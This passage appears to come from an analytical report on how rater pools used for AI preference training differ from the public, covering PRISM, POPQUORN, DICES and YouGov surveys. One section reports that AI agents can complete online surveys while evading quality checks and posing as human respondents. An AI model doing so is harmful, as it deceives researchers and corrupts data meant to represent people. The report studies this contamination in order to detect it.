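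A narrow sample can also hide the existence of a preference. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can refuse the proposed split, leaving both players with nothing. Some people refuse offers of more than half the money. Henrich and colleagues note that researchers had not seen this among students and had not predicted it. Researchers discovered it by running the game in small-scale societies, and later studies of representative samples found a weaker version among Western adults. The equivalent in rating work would be a kind of answer that some people strongly want but that nobody in the rater pool or on the developer's staff has thought of offering.

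The title of that paper plays on WEIRD, an acronym for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. In a sample of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, 96% of participants came from Western industrialized countries, which have 12% of the world's population. An American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as someone outside the West. Western countries also differ from one another. In a survey of six of them, only Americans preferred a choice of 50 ice cream flavors to a choice of ten. American raters might similarly have an unusual liking for answers that list many options, but a survey about ice cream is not enough to establish that.

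### Why students can look as varied as the public

There is only weak evidence that students are more alike than other people, although psychologists have generally assumed they are. A developer who assumes the same might expect range restriction in any pool that draws on students. Peterson examined four meta-analyses of the question, with more than 650,000 participants in total, and found students only slightly more homogeneous than other adults. Hanel and Vione expected the same result, but the spread among students within countries did not differ significantly from the spread among the public on any of their twelve variables. The typical student also varied as much from one country to another as the typical member of the public did.

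Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the spreads are equal, and one of the twelve tests came very close to significance. The personality results are also weak evidence. Each trait was measured with two questions whose answers barely correlated, so much of the spread in both groups was probably noise, which would make the spreads look alike. But the attitude scales were more reliable and gave the same result.

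People of similar ages can still vary widely in their attitudes, because age usually accounts for little of the variation in an attitude. The students' ages had a standard deviation of 6.6 years, which is 41% of the 16.1 years for everyone else. Suppose age and an attitude correlate at 0.20 among the public, so that age accounts for 4% of the attitude's variance. If a pool has 41% of the public's spread in age, the range restriction formula implies that the spread of the attitude will shrink by less than 2%, which Hanel and Vione could not have detected. The correlation will fall from 0.20 to 0.08.

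Student raters may therefore disagree about as much as the public does and still tell a developer very little about older people. Checking a pool's overall disagreement won't reveal this problem, so the developer has to check the spread of each trait that might matter.

Students can even be more varied than a group of working adults. *How Random is That?* describes an experiment in which Arizona judges set bail for a prostitute. The researchers first reminded some of the judges of death. Those judges set an average bail of $450, and the others $50. The reminder's effect on students depended on whether they disapproved of prostitution, and students varied more on that than judges did. Developers that replace general raters with members of one profession could narrow the range of views in the same way, at least on questions on which its members mostly agree.

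Student samples also differ from one another. Basil describes a comparison by Peterson and Merunka of about four dozen student samples that had answered questions about ethics. The averages, spreads and correlations between answers all differed significantly from sample to sample. Matching results from raters at two universities would therefore give a developer some evidence about students in general, but students at a third university might still answer differently.

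### Crowd marketplaces and opt-in panels

Crowd marketplaces reach a wider range of ages and occupations than a campus does. In 2012, Berinsky, Huber and Lenz found that American MTurk workers resembled the public more closely than the in-person convenience samples common in political science experiments did, but less closely than internet panels or national probability samples did. The workers tended to be younger and more liberal than the public.

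The people who do this kind of work also differ by country. Posch and colleagues surveyed more than 11,000 workers in ten countries on Figure Eight, another marketplace, and found that their demographics and how much the income mattered to them varied widely between countries. If raters in two countries prefer different answers, it may be because piecework attracts different sorts of people in each.

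A laboratory can reach fewer workers on MTurk than the number of registered accounts suggests. In 2015, Stewart and colleagues estimated that a typical laboratory using MTurk draws on about 7,300 workers. They used capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. If a laboratory recruits 1,000 workers for each of two studies and 137 people take part in both, then the first group made up about 13.7% of the available workers, which implies a total of about 7,300. The researchers also found that half of the workers left and were replaced within about seven months. A year-long rating project therefore draws on a small pool whose members keep changing, and many of them will have done similar tasks for other employers.

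In 2023, the Pew Research Center compared survey results with 28 benchmarks from high-quality sources such as government surveys. Three samples from opt-in panels, whose members sign up themselves, were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points even after weighting, compared with 2.6 points for three panels recruited by random sampling of addresses. The opt-in error rose to about 11 points for adults under 30 and for Hispanic adults. Pew attributed much of it to "bogus respondents", who make little effort to answer truthfully and often just say yes. If a pool has few young or Hispanic people, weighting will therefore give the most weight to the least accurate answers.

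These benchmarks are facts, such as whether someone receives a particular government benefit, so they can't measure the error in a question of taste. Part of the error also comes from misreporting rather than selection. Most comparisons between platforms measure how carefully people answer. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, found that participants from Prolific and CloudResearch, two companies that recruit people for online studies, gave better data than those from MTurk, the survey company Qualtrics or an undergraduate pool. Political Communication Report (2026) describes more straightlining, or giving the same answer all the way down a list, in convenience panels than in probability-based ones, and a tendency for it to increase the longer people belong to a panel. Raters who answer carefully can still have different preferences from the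 rest of the public.

### What carries over from a convenience sample

Many experimenters think critics exaggerate the problem, and they have good evidence of this for their own kind of research. They usually want to know what effect a treatment has, such as whether reading a news story raises support for a welfare program. They randomly assign participants to read the story or not, then compare the two groups.

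Druckman and Kam used simulations to find when a student sample would give the wrong answer. They generated three samples of 200 people who differed in how settled their opinions were: students, nearly all with unsettled views; a random sample of the public; and delegates to a political convention, nearly all with settled views. When the story had the same effect on everyone, all three samples gave the correct effect on average. When the story instead moved people with completely unsettled views by five points and people with completely settled views not at all, the average effect depended on who was in the sample.

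| Simulated sample | Settledness of opinions, from 0 to 1 | Average effect found |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 90% at 0, 10% at 1 | 4.5 |
| Random sample of the public | Centered on 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Convention delegates | 10% at 0, 90% at 1 | 0.5 |

A researcher who measures how settled each person's views are, and lets the effect vary with it, gets the right pattern from any of the three samples. Even the 10% minority among the students is large enough to show it. Druckman and Kam conclude that using students is a problem only when an effect differs between people, the students are unusual on the trait behind the difference, and the researcher leaves that trait out of the analysis. They think critics should have to show that this has happened before dismissing a study.

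Experiments run on both MTurk workers and national probability samples have mostly found similar effects. *Generalizability of survey experiments* (Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues, 2015) compared 20 such experiments and found a correlation of 0.75 between the effects in the two samples. A later set of 12 paired studies, with 40 pairs of estimates, found a correlation of 0.85. Random error in the estimates tends to lower these correlations, so the true agreement may be closer.

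The match could be this good because treatments affect nearly everyone alike, or because they affect people differently in ways unrelated to who joins a convenience sample. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, compared effects within subgroups and found that people mostly responded alike. The match is worse where researchers expect subgroups to respond differently. Krupnikov and Levine tested treatments of this kind and found a correlation of only 0.41 between MTurk workers and a panel run by the polling company YouGov. Henrich and colleagues give further exceptions. For instance, hiding players' choices from the experimenter changes students' offers in the Dictator Game much more than other adults' offers.

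These findings are less reassuring for a developer, because a sample can give the right effect but the wrong average. Suppose 40% of the public and 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, and adding an apology to the blunt answer raises both figures by eight points. An experimenter testing whether apologies help will find the correct eight-point effect in either group. But a reward model trained on the raters' choices will score the blunt answer higher with or without the apology, although most of the public prefers the gentle one in both cases.

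Basil and colleagues found this pattern in real data after the death of Princess Diana. Students, visitors to a website and people reached by random telephone dialing differed in how strongly they identified with Diana. In all three samples, people who identified more were keener to watch the funeral, and the strength of that relationship was statistically the same. Basil considers student samples poor for describing a population but much more defensible for testing a theory. Druckman and Kam agree about description, accepting in a footnote that their simulated students and delegates would be the wrong samples for estimating how settled the public's opinions are.

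A preference pair is already a comparison, so it has more in common with an effect than with an average. A rater's general harshness cancels out, leaving only how much more the rater likes one answer than the other. The experimenters' defence holds, and nearly any pool will do, if almost everyone responds to the two answers alike. But if the answers divide people, the result will depend on the mix of tastes in the pool, just as the simulated effect depended on the mix of settled and unsettled opinions. The standard reward model has no term for the rater, which is the omission Druckman and Kam warn about.

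Their view of who should carry the burden of proof is also harder to accept for rater pools. Researchers have checked dozens of effects from persuasion experiments against national samples and found that most replicate, whereas a developer trains on many thousands of pairs, usually without checking any of them against an outside source.

### AI agents in survey panels

Everything so far assumes that the respondents are people. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI agent could complete online surveys and evade the usual quality checks, which raised the question of how many respondents are already AI agents. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and ran an automated check for agents. It flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on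 every other platform.

Even on MTurk, the flagged respondents were probably not modern chatbots. Gordon and colleagues gave the same survey to three chatbots, which did better than humans on nearly all the quality measures. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, as one would expect from the simple scripts people have used to cheat on surveys for decades. The differences in quality between human respondents were several times as large as the effect of agents. Quality was highest on panels that recruit their own members and lowest on marketplaces that pass on respondents from many suppliers.

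The study has an obvious conflict of interest. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific paid for the study, built the detector, and employs two of the study's authors. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate, and objects that nobody outside the company can verify the results because Prolific has not released the detector. In a pilot, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. This is a good result, but a pilot of this size can't rule out a false alarm rate of about 2%, so the rates of 1% or less could consist entirely of false alarms. The pilot also can't show whether the detector would catch agents built to evade it.

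*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much worse results. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI. People tested in person failed 2.4% of the time, so false positives could explain a good part of the 6% but hardly any of the 41%. The two studies used different tests, and Gordon's team recruited people with high approval ratings, so both could be right about their own samples. Both found that the rate varies greatly between platforms and that some platforms have few agents. Both sets of figures will also date quickly. Gordon told Retraction Watch that it was hard to predict even a couple of months ahead.

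The kind of automated account in a pool matters as much as the number. Suppose 55% of the people in a pool prefer the blunt answer, and 16% of the accounts are not people. If those accounts click at random, the blunt answer's share falls to 54%, which changes little. If they all run a chatbot that prefers the gentle answer, the blunt answer's share falls to 46% and the gentle answer gets the majority.

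Agents also cause coverage error by adding accounts to the sampling frame that belong to nobody in the target population, whereas coverage error usually means that people are missing from the frame. One operator may run many of these accounts. An account can claim any age or nationality, and weighting relies on those claims. Suppose a pool of 1,000 accounts includes 20 real people over 65 and 10 agents that claim to be over 65, and that this age group makes up 20% of the population. The agents are 1% of the accounts, but weighting by age gives them almost 7% of the total weight and a third of the weight in any estimate of what older people want.

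A real person can also use their own account but let a chatbot choose the answers. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* calls this partial mediation, as opposed to full delegation to an agent, and puts reported use of language models at nearly a third in text-heavy crowd work. Gordon and colleagues also found signs of it, mainly on open-ended or difficult questions. Identity checks would not catch these people because their age and nationality are genuine, as are those of the paid raters whom employers have caught using AI. A chatbot does little harm to a rating if it only polishes the wording of a person's opinion, but it does damage if it chooses the answer.

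## Annotation studies that record who gave each rating

A skewed rater pool matters only to the extent that the people it over-represents judge answers differently from everyone else. A few datasets help measure that difference because they link every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. In these datasets, the differences between groups are usually modest and help very little in predicting how any one person will rate an answer.

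### PRISM: 1,500 people and 21 models

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* describes the most detailed example. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. They matched the US and UK samples, of at least 300 people each, to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, though not exactly. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies with quotas so that the few countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. The pool still leans White, Western and educated.

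Each person first completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from an AI model. The researchers then asked each person to have six live conversations: two about anything, two about the person's values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of the 21 models answered the opening message, in 50 words or fewer, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to the person. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good. They collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

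People's backgrounds had some influence on what they talked about. Of the links the researchers tested between identity and topic, 11% were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But people with very different backgrounds also asked the same things. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked nearly identical questions about whether God exists.

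The researchers then used 6,669 conversations to rank the 21 models by how often each beat the others in the same person's ratings. PaLM 2 fell four places when they counted only Americans' ratings. Llama-7B fell seven places among people in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven among people in Africa. All of these models are now obsolete, but a shift of seven places out of 21 would matter on any leaderboard.

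Some of that movement is probably noise. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people at random, the scores of the top ten models overlapped heavily, so two samples from the same population could easily produce different rankings. The examples are also the models that moved most in each group, so they exaggerate the typical effect. A region could also favor a model because of what its people asked about. Zephyr-7B, for example, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, but the two differ in topics and incentives as well as in people.

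The last of PRISM's three analyses, and the most relevant to a developer, measures how well a model chosen by a small group suits everybody. The researchers drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the US sample, found each group's favorite model, and checked how well it suited the whole sample. They did the same with groups of 100 containing only men, only White people, or only people aged 45 and over. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the public poorly, and the models picked by all-male groups suited the public less well than those picked by mixed groups of the same size.

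The all-White groups served the US sample as a whole better than mixed groups of 100 did, but left non-White people worse off. This is plausibly because White people are the majority, so a group drawn only from them identifies the majority's favorite more reliably. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would conclude that leaving minorities out had improved the pool.

Even the most popular model usually wasn't people's first choice. When Americans saw it alongside three others, they rated it highest 45% of the time, compared with an expected 25% if people liked all four equally. This analysis only chose among existing models, though other researchers have since retrained models on parts of PRISM.

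### How large the gaps between groups are

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so few of them rated the same answers. Researchers need to give everyone the same material to measure differences between groups more directly. Pei and Jurgens did this in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) with POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 responses from 1,484 people. They recruited through Prolific and matched the sample to the US population on sex, age and race. One group of 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, and another of 506 rated how polite 3,718 workplace emails were, both on scales from 1 to 5.

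The table gives the average gaps in points, after allowing for the other traits and for which texts each person saw.

| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Black raters compared with White raters | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| Hispanic raters compared with White raters | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Ages 60–64 compared with 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Graduate degree compared with high school | +0.05 | −0.14 |

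The largest gaps are about 8% of the scale's range, and they depend on the task. Education made almost no difference to offensiveness ratings, but people with degrees rated the same emails as less polite than people without degrees did. A developer therefore can't assume that the traits that matter for one task will matter for another.

Several of these gaps are less certain than the published significance tests suggest. The regression has a term for each text but none for each rater, so it treats 50 ratings from one person much as if 50 people had given them. If raters' general harshness accounted for a tenth of the remaining variation, the standard errors should be about 2.4 times as large. The reported gap of 0.18 points in offensiveness between Black and Asian raters would then no longer be significant, though the gap of 0.31 between the oldest and youngest groups in the table still would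 be significant.

The Reddit comments already had offensiveness scores from an earlier project. White raters' averages correlated 0.66 with those scores, and Black and Asian raters' averages only about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that the original raters were probably mostly White. That may well be true, but these correlations can't show it, because the gap could come from the number of raters in each group. A sample that mirrors the US population supplies about six White raters per comment and only about one Black or Asian rater, and one person's rating is much noisier than the average of six. Given how little the raters agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29), that difference in numbers alone would reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42.

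Raters' attitudes may affect their ratings more than their demographic categories do. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran two online studies of toxic language with politically diverse raters. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. If their ratings were averaged over both kinds of text, these raters could look neither strict nor lenient, even though they disagreed with the others about which texts were toxic.

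*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings of chatbot safety. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity, which makes the groups easier to compare but doesn't mirror the population. They removed 19 raters for poor work and analyzed the other 104.

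They found that some demographic traits mattered more than others, and that raters in a diverse pool disagreed a great deal. Among ethnic groups, Latine raters agreed with each other most on a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement, while White raters did on measures that don't. One possible reason is that White raters used one label more often, which raises raw agreement.

In-house safety specialists disagreed with the majority of public raters on 34% of the conversations. The specialists said "unsafe" and the public "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. The researchers deliberately chose many conversations that had earlier been labeled "unsafe", so the gap would be smaller in ordinary use. Still, a developer's choice between expert and public raters would matter more here than the demographic gaps in POPQUORN might suggest.

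### Why demographics predict individuals poorly

If groups differ, a rater's age, sex and ethnicity should help a model predict that rater's answers. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this on toxic content in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. They started with models that predict each rater's labels separately and added layers shared by raters of the same demographic group. The extra layers didn't significantly improve the predictions. The ecological fallacy is to assume that what is true of a group on average, such as women, is true of a particular woman.

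Orlikowski and other colleagues tried again with large language models in *Beyond Demographics* (2025). Training the models on raters' gender, age, race and education brought no significant improvement either, but training them on each rater's own earlier ratings helped by a relatively large margin. The data included POPQUORN, so group membership is a poor guide to individuals even in a dataset where ratings differ between groups.

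These two results are compatible. If people within each group differ by about one point on the same comment, and the two groups are equally large, the 0.29-point gap between Black and White raters would account for about 2% of the variance in ratings. Knowing a rater's group would reduce a typical prediction error by 1%, which an experiment could easily miss. A randomly chosen Black rater would find the comment more offensive than a randomly chosen White rater about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

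A small difference between groups can still determine what a model learns, because training averages over individuals. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer the blunt answer to the gentle one. Knowing someone's group lets a developer guess their choice correctly only 55% of the time. But switching the rater pool from the first group to the second reverses which answer gets the higher reward. With the weak drift penalty from the earlier example, that switch would cut the trained model's share of blunt answers from 88% to 12%.

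Who is in the pool can therefore still matter, even when demographics predict individual ratings poorly. But the poor prediction does strengthen the earlier doubts about demographic weighting. If age, sex, race and education account for little of the disagreement, much of the difference between raters and the public could come from other traits. A rater's past ratings presumably reflect some of those traits, along with personal habits such as scoring everything low.

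Developers might also try to fill gaps in a pool by asking an AI model to answer as a member of the missing group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models on three rating tasks, including POPQUORN's two. Without demographic instructions, the models matched White, college-educated raters best. Telling a model to judge as a member of a group tended to bring its ratings closer to that group's real ratings if the group was a majority, and further from them if it was a minority. The effect was strongest for offensiveness. Unlike the correlations with the older Reddit scores, this comparison included checks for the effect of having fewer minority raters.

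### Groups that look the same

The strongest evidence of similarity between groups comes from a study of everyday advice. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, wrote 2,262 dilemmas with the help of a language model. In one, a manager is as frightened of layoffs as the team is, and wonders whether to admit it. Each dilemma offers two actions, one of which shows a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Ten people from a pool of 550 judged each dilemma. The researchers then calculated how often each demographic group chose the action that showed the trait.

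The rates varied little between groups. Raters from the United States, England and elsewhere all chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. Men and women differed by at most two points on any of the four traits. Age groups differed by at most six points, with people aged 18 to 34 choosing empathy 47% of the time and those aged 45 to 54 choosing it 41%. The researchers took this as a sign that such preferences are fairly stable across groups.

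That reading is reasonable for broad tendencies, but each rate is an average over hundreds of dilemmas, so opposite differences cancel out. Younger people might favor empathy more than their elders in family disputes and less at work, leaving the overall rates equal. Dilemmas with an obvious answer also dilute any difference. If two groups differed by 15 points on a third of the dilemmas and agreed on the rest, the overall gap would be only five points. The researchers collected judgements for each dilemma, so the data could reveal such patterns, but ten people per dilemma are too few to compare groups on any single one.

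Two groups can give an item the same average rating and still disagree about it. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a comment about abortion laws that four men and four women in POPQUORN rated for offensiveness. Both averages were 2.5 out of 5, but the men all chose 2 or 3, while two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Eight people are too few to show a general difference between men and women, but the averages alone hide the one person who found the comment very offensive.

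A narrow rater pool also weakens null results. Raters from outside the United States and England supplied about 7% of the ratings in the advice study, so it provides little evidence about them. One of the five datasets used in *Beyond Demographics* included only raters over 50, according to Occhipinti and colleagues, which would hide much of any effect of age. This range restriction doesn't explain every null result, because POPQUORN covers all adult ages. But every POPQUORN rater had chosen to work on Prolific, and a 70-year-old who does online piecework may have more in common with a 25-year-old who does the same than most 70-year-olds do.

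Finding a difference between groups in such a pool is more informative than finding none. If Black and White raters on Prolific differ, that difference exists at least among people who all use Prolific, but finding no difference there doesn't rule out one in the wider public.

### When the raters are experts

People often expect hiring professionals to solve the problem of disagreement between raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practicing together and discussing their differences, then rated the responses on eight five-point scales with detailed descriptions.

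The three psychiatrists agreed poorly. Single-rater reliability was 0.27, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. Only about 27% of the variance in one psychiatrist's ratings reflected differences between the responses, and the rest was disagreement and error. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised reliability to 0.53. By the standard formula, reaching 0.75 would take about nine psychiatrists.

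Much of the disagreement followed a pattern. On one scale, raters judged whether the AI had been clear about its limits. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. In an interview, Rater C explained that to earn a high mark, the AI had to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Adding more psychiatrists wouldn't settle which standard is right, because their average rating would depend on how many who held each standard the developer happened to hire.

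Jafari and colleagues argue that each psychiatrist applied a coherent clinical philosophy: one put safety first, another wanted patients to stay engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. The interviews support this, but the ratings support it less clearly. The paper describes every scale as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but it interprets Rater C's high scores on the two harm scales as seeing more harm. If 5 does mean best on those scales, Rater C, who was hardest on the AI's disclaimers, also rated its answers the safest.

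Some of this disagreement also wouldn't affect a reward model trained on preference pairs. The reliability figure counts a rater's general harshness as disagreement, but harshness cancels out when the same rater compares two responses. A rater who gives nearly every response a 2 might still clearly prefer some to others, which this scale couldn't show. The responses all came from capable models, so they may also have been too similar in quality for high reliability.

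The three psychiatrists differed most over responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least over those about ADHD. Three people are too few to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists, but their disagreement shows that "a psychiatrist approved it" can mean quite different things depending on the psychiatrist.

### Ratings that may not be preferences

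Some of the disagreement in these studies may not reflect what people want. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right that many ratings express no stable preference, a better sampling frame will broaden the range of raters without reducing this noise.

Their most vivid evidence comes from PRISM, where some people happened to rate an identical reply from the same model more than once. One person rated a polite response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. The researchers examined 44 repeats whose ratings differed by at least 15 points and judged that in 25 of them, the content gave nobody a plausible reason for a preference. In another 14, people seemed to have made up their minds on the spot. For instance, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive.

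These cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Their estimates of its frequency are hard to reconcile. For PRISM, they report inconsistency in 20% of 683 similar pairs in the main results, but in 55% of 43,933 pairs in a robustness check at the same threshold. The larger number of pairs is suspiciously close to 48,066, the most that could come from comparing the four opening answers within each conversation. If the check did compare those answers, many of the "inconsistencies" are just people preferring one model's answer to another's. PRISM also hid the scores from its raters, so a 15-point difference may reflect little more than imprecise use of the slider.

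The evidence about harm is more systematic. In PluriHarms, the second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. When two requests asked for the same thing in different words, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version 0.

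To measure each rater's inconsistency, the researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores requests on the same theme similarly. A ratio near 1 means the theme doesn't help predict the score, which the researchers interpret as weak or absent preferences. Dividing by the rater's own variance avoids penalizing raters who use the whole scale.

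But the ratio doesn't measure whether raters would give the same scores if asked again. Suppose one rater gives every self-harm request about 90 and every privacy request about 20, while another gives the worst requests in both themes 90 and the mildest 20. The first rater's ratio is near 0 and the second's is near 1, although both might repeat their scores exactly. The second rater judges requests by severity instead of subject, which is arguably the better way to judge harm.

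Raters with higher ratios gave lower harm scores on average, with a correlation of −0.65. The more consistent half of the pool rated requests 13 points more harmful than the other half did. The paper presents this gap as the effect of filtering, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the whole pool's average by only about half as much. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters are biased towards leniency. It could equally be that lenient people draw finer distinctions within a theme, which raises their ratios even if their ratings are stable.

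The 18.6% figure for reversed verdicts is similarly ambiguous. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50. They counted 17 requests whose verdict changed when only the more consistent half of the raters could vote, and 11 when only the less consistent half could. Together these would make 18.6% of about 150 requests, so the published figure may combine both comparisons. In that case, removing the less consistent half reversed about 11% of verdicts. Close cases also depend partly on which five raters are drawn, so splitting the pool in half some other way would probably have reversed a few verdicts too.

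Such a filter may do little to narrow the pool demographically, because age, education, income, race, sex and politics had almost no relation to the ratio among the 97 raters whom the researchers could analyze. But the filtered pool would contain fewer of the people who see less harm. This is close to selecting raters on the judgement itself, which demographic weights can't correct. A safer check, which the researchers also recommend, would be to ask people the same question twice and compare their answers. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

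Other quality filters can unintentionally change a pool's demographics. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters from DICES for signs of poor work, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Those removed included 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters. With numbers this small, chance may explain part of the imbalance. Most of those removed were probably careless, but the same-label check would also have flagged someone who sincerely thought every conversation was safe.

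## Surveys of national samples judging model answers

Most raters in the annotation studies had signed up for online piecework, so their ratings can't show what everyone else would choose. Researchers can study this more directly by having a survey company assemble a sample that resembles a whole country and asking its members to judge model answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They found wide differences in preferences within each country, many of which ordinary preference data would miss because models rarely offer the answers that some people want.

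### Sixty prompts with four answers each

The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or a question about who the Normans were. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose a favorite from four short answers to each. Professional translators produced French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi versions, and participants in India read either Hindi or English.

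One of the four was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model. For the other three, the researchers asked the same model for answers reflecting different values. They then picked two from opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced answer. In 70% of the sets, the dimension was one of two that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had identified in the World Values Survey:

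- **Traditional or secular-rational.** Traditional values stress religion, family ties, authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give these less weight and are more open to social change.
- **Survival or self-expression.** Survival values put economic and physical security first and go with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values stress tolerance, the environment and having a say in decisions.

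An exploratory study with about 200 people in each country had pointed to these two dimensions. Participants could write the answer they would have liked, and the two dimensions separated what people wanted well.

In the main survey, a secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each participant's score on a dimension was the average of their choices on it. In every country, scores were most concentrated near the balanced point, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

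The five countries' distributions looked similar. This is surprising, because Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions explain much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reason is the everyday prompts, since the World Values Survey covers matters like abortion and the importance of God. For prompts like these, a developer might learn more from varied raters within one country than from similar raters in five countries.

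### What the 41% means

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts in their own words. A judge built on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0. On the hand-labeled answers, the judge was right 80% to 84% of the time for the first dimension and 88% to 91% for the second. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values.

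Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. They counted a person as matched if the person scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. For example, if the lowest model scores were 0.55 and 0.60, a person with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 would not count, because 0.4 is below 0.60. The other 59% of people scored below every model on at least one dimension.

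The 41% describes people's values only when they turned down the default Llama answer, so it is not the share of people who like what models give them. Participants chose the default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. If all four answers were equally popular, the figure would be 25%. The main analysis leaves these choices out for a fair reason: the default answer usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, which would have given that side two of the four options. When the researchers put the default choices back, scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in every country still scored on the survival side, and the other dimension stayed balanced.

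The scores are also noisy. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions. If Americans chose the default answer on 61% of these prompts too, they had five or six usable choices left, or fewer than three per dimension. Someone who made three choices at random would score on the traditional side 37% of the time. If the lowest model scores were exactly at the balanced point, about 40% of people choosing at random would count as matched, which is almost the published figure. Each model's score averages about 20 prompts per dimension, so models would cluster more tightly than people even if their answers varied just as much.

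None of this explains why the models cluster on one side, so the finding about models is stronger than the finding about people. The finding about people would be more convincing if those who chose traditional answers on half of their prompts also tended to choose them on the other half.

### How YouGov finds a national sample

The survey company YouGov recruited the participants to match each country's adults on age, gender, education and region, and on race in the United States. YouGov's *Methodology* describes the company's approach as nonprobability sampling. Any adult can join its online panel and earn points for completing surveys. The company invites a selection of members who as a group match the target population, then weights the results.

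YouGov's *YG Matching and weighting basic description 2024* (2026) describes a more elaborate version. The company draws a random sample from the target population, then looks for the panel members who most resemble each sampled person on a large set of variables from consumer and voter databases. It interviews those panel members instead of the people sampled. This reproduces combinations of traits better than a separate quota for each trait would.

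Under either method, respondents have chosen to join a panel, so the result is closer to a quota sample than to a probability sample. YouGov acknowledges that weighting can't account for characteristics it leaves out, a weakness that also affected the matched election survey Chooi analyzed. YouGov argues that internet use is now so widespread that people online hold mostly the same views as people offline. That claim is easier to accept for France than for India, where the survey also excluded people who read neither Hindi nor English.

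A figure such as the 61% for the default answer could therefore be several points off. This problem does less to weaken the evidence that people within a country differ. If panel members choose very different answers, the wider public probably does too, since an online panel is more likely to leave out some kinds of people than to include kinds not found in the public.

### Preferences that nobody offers an answer for

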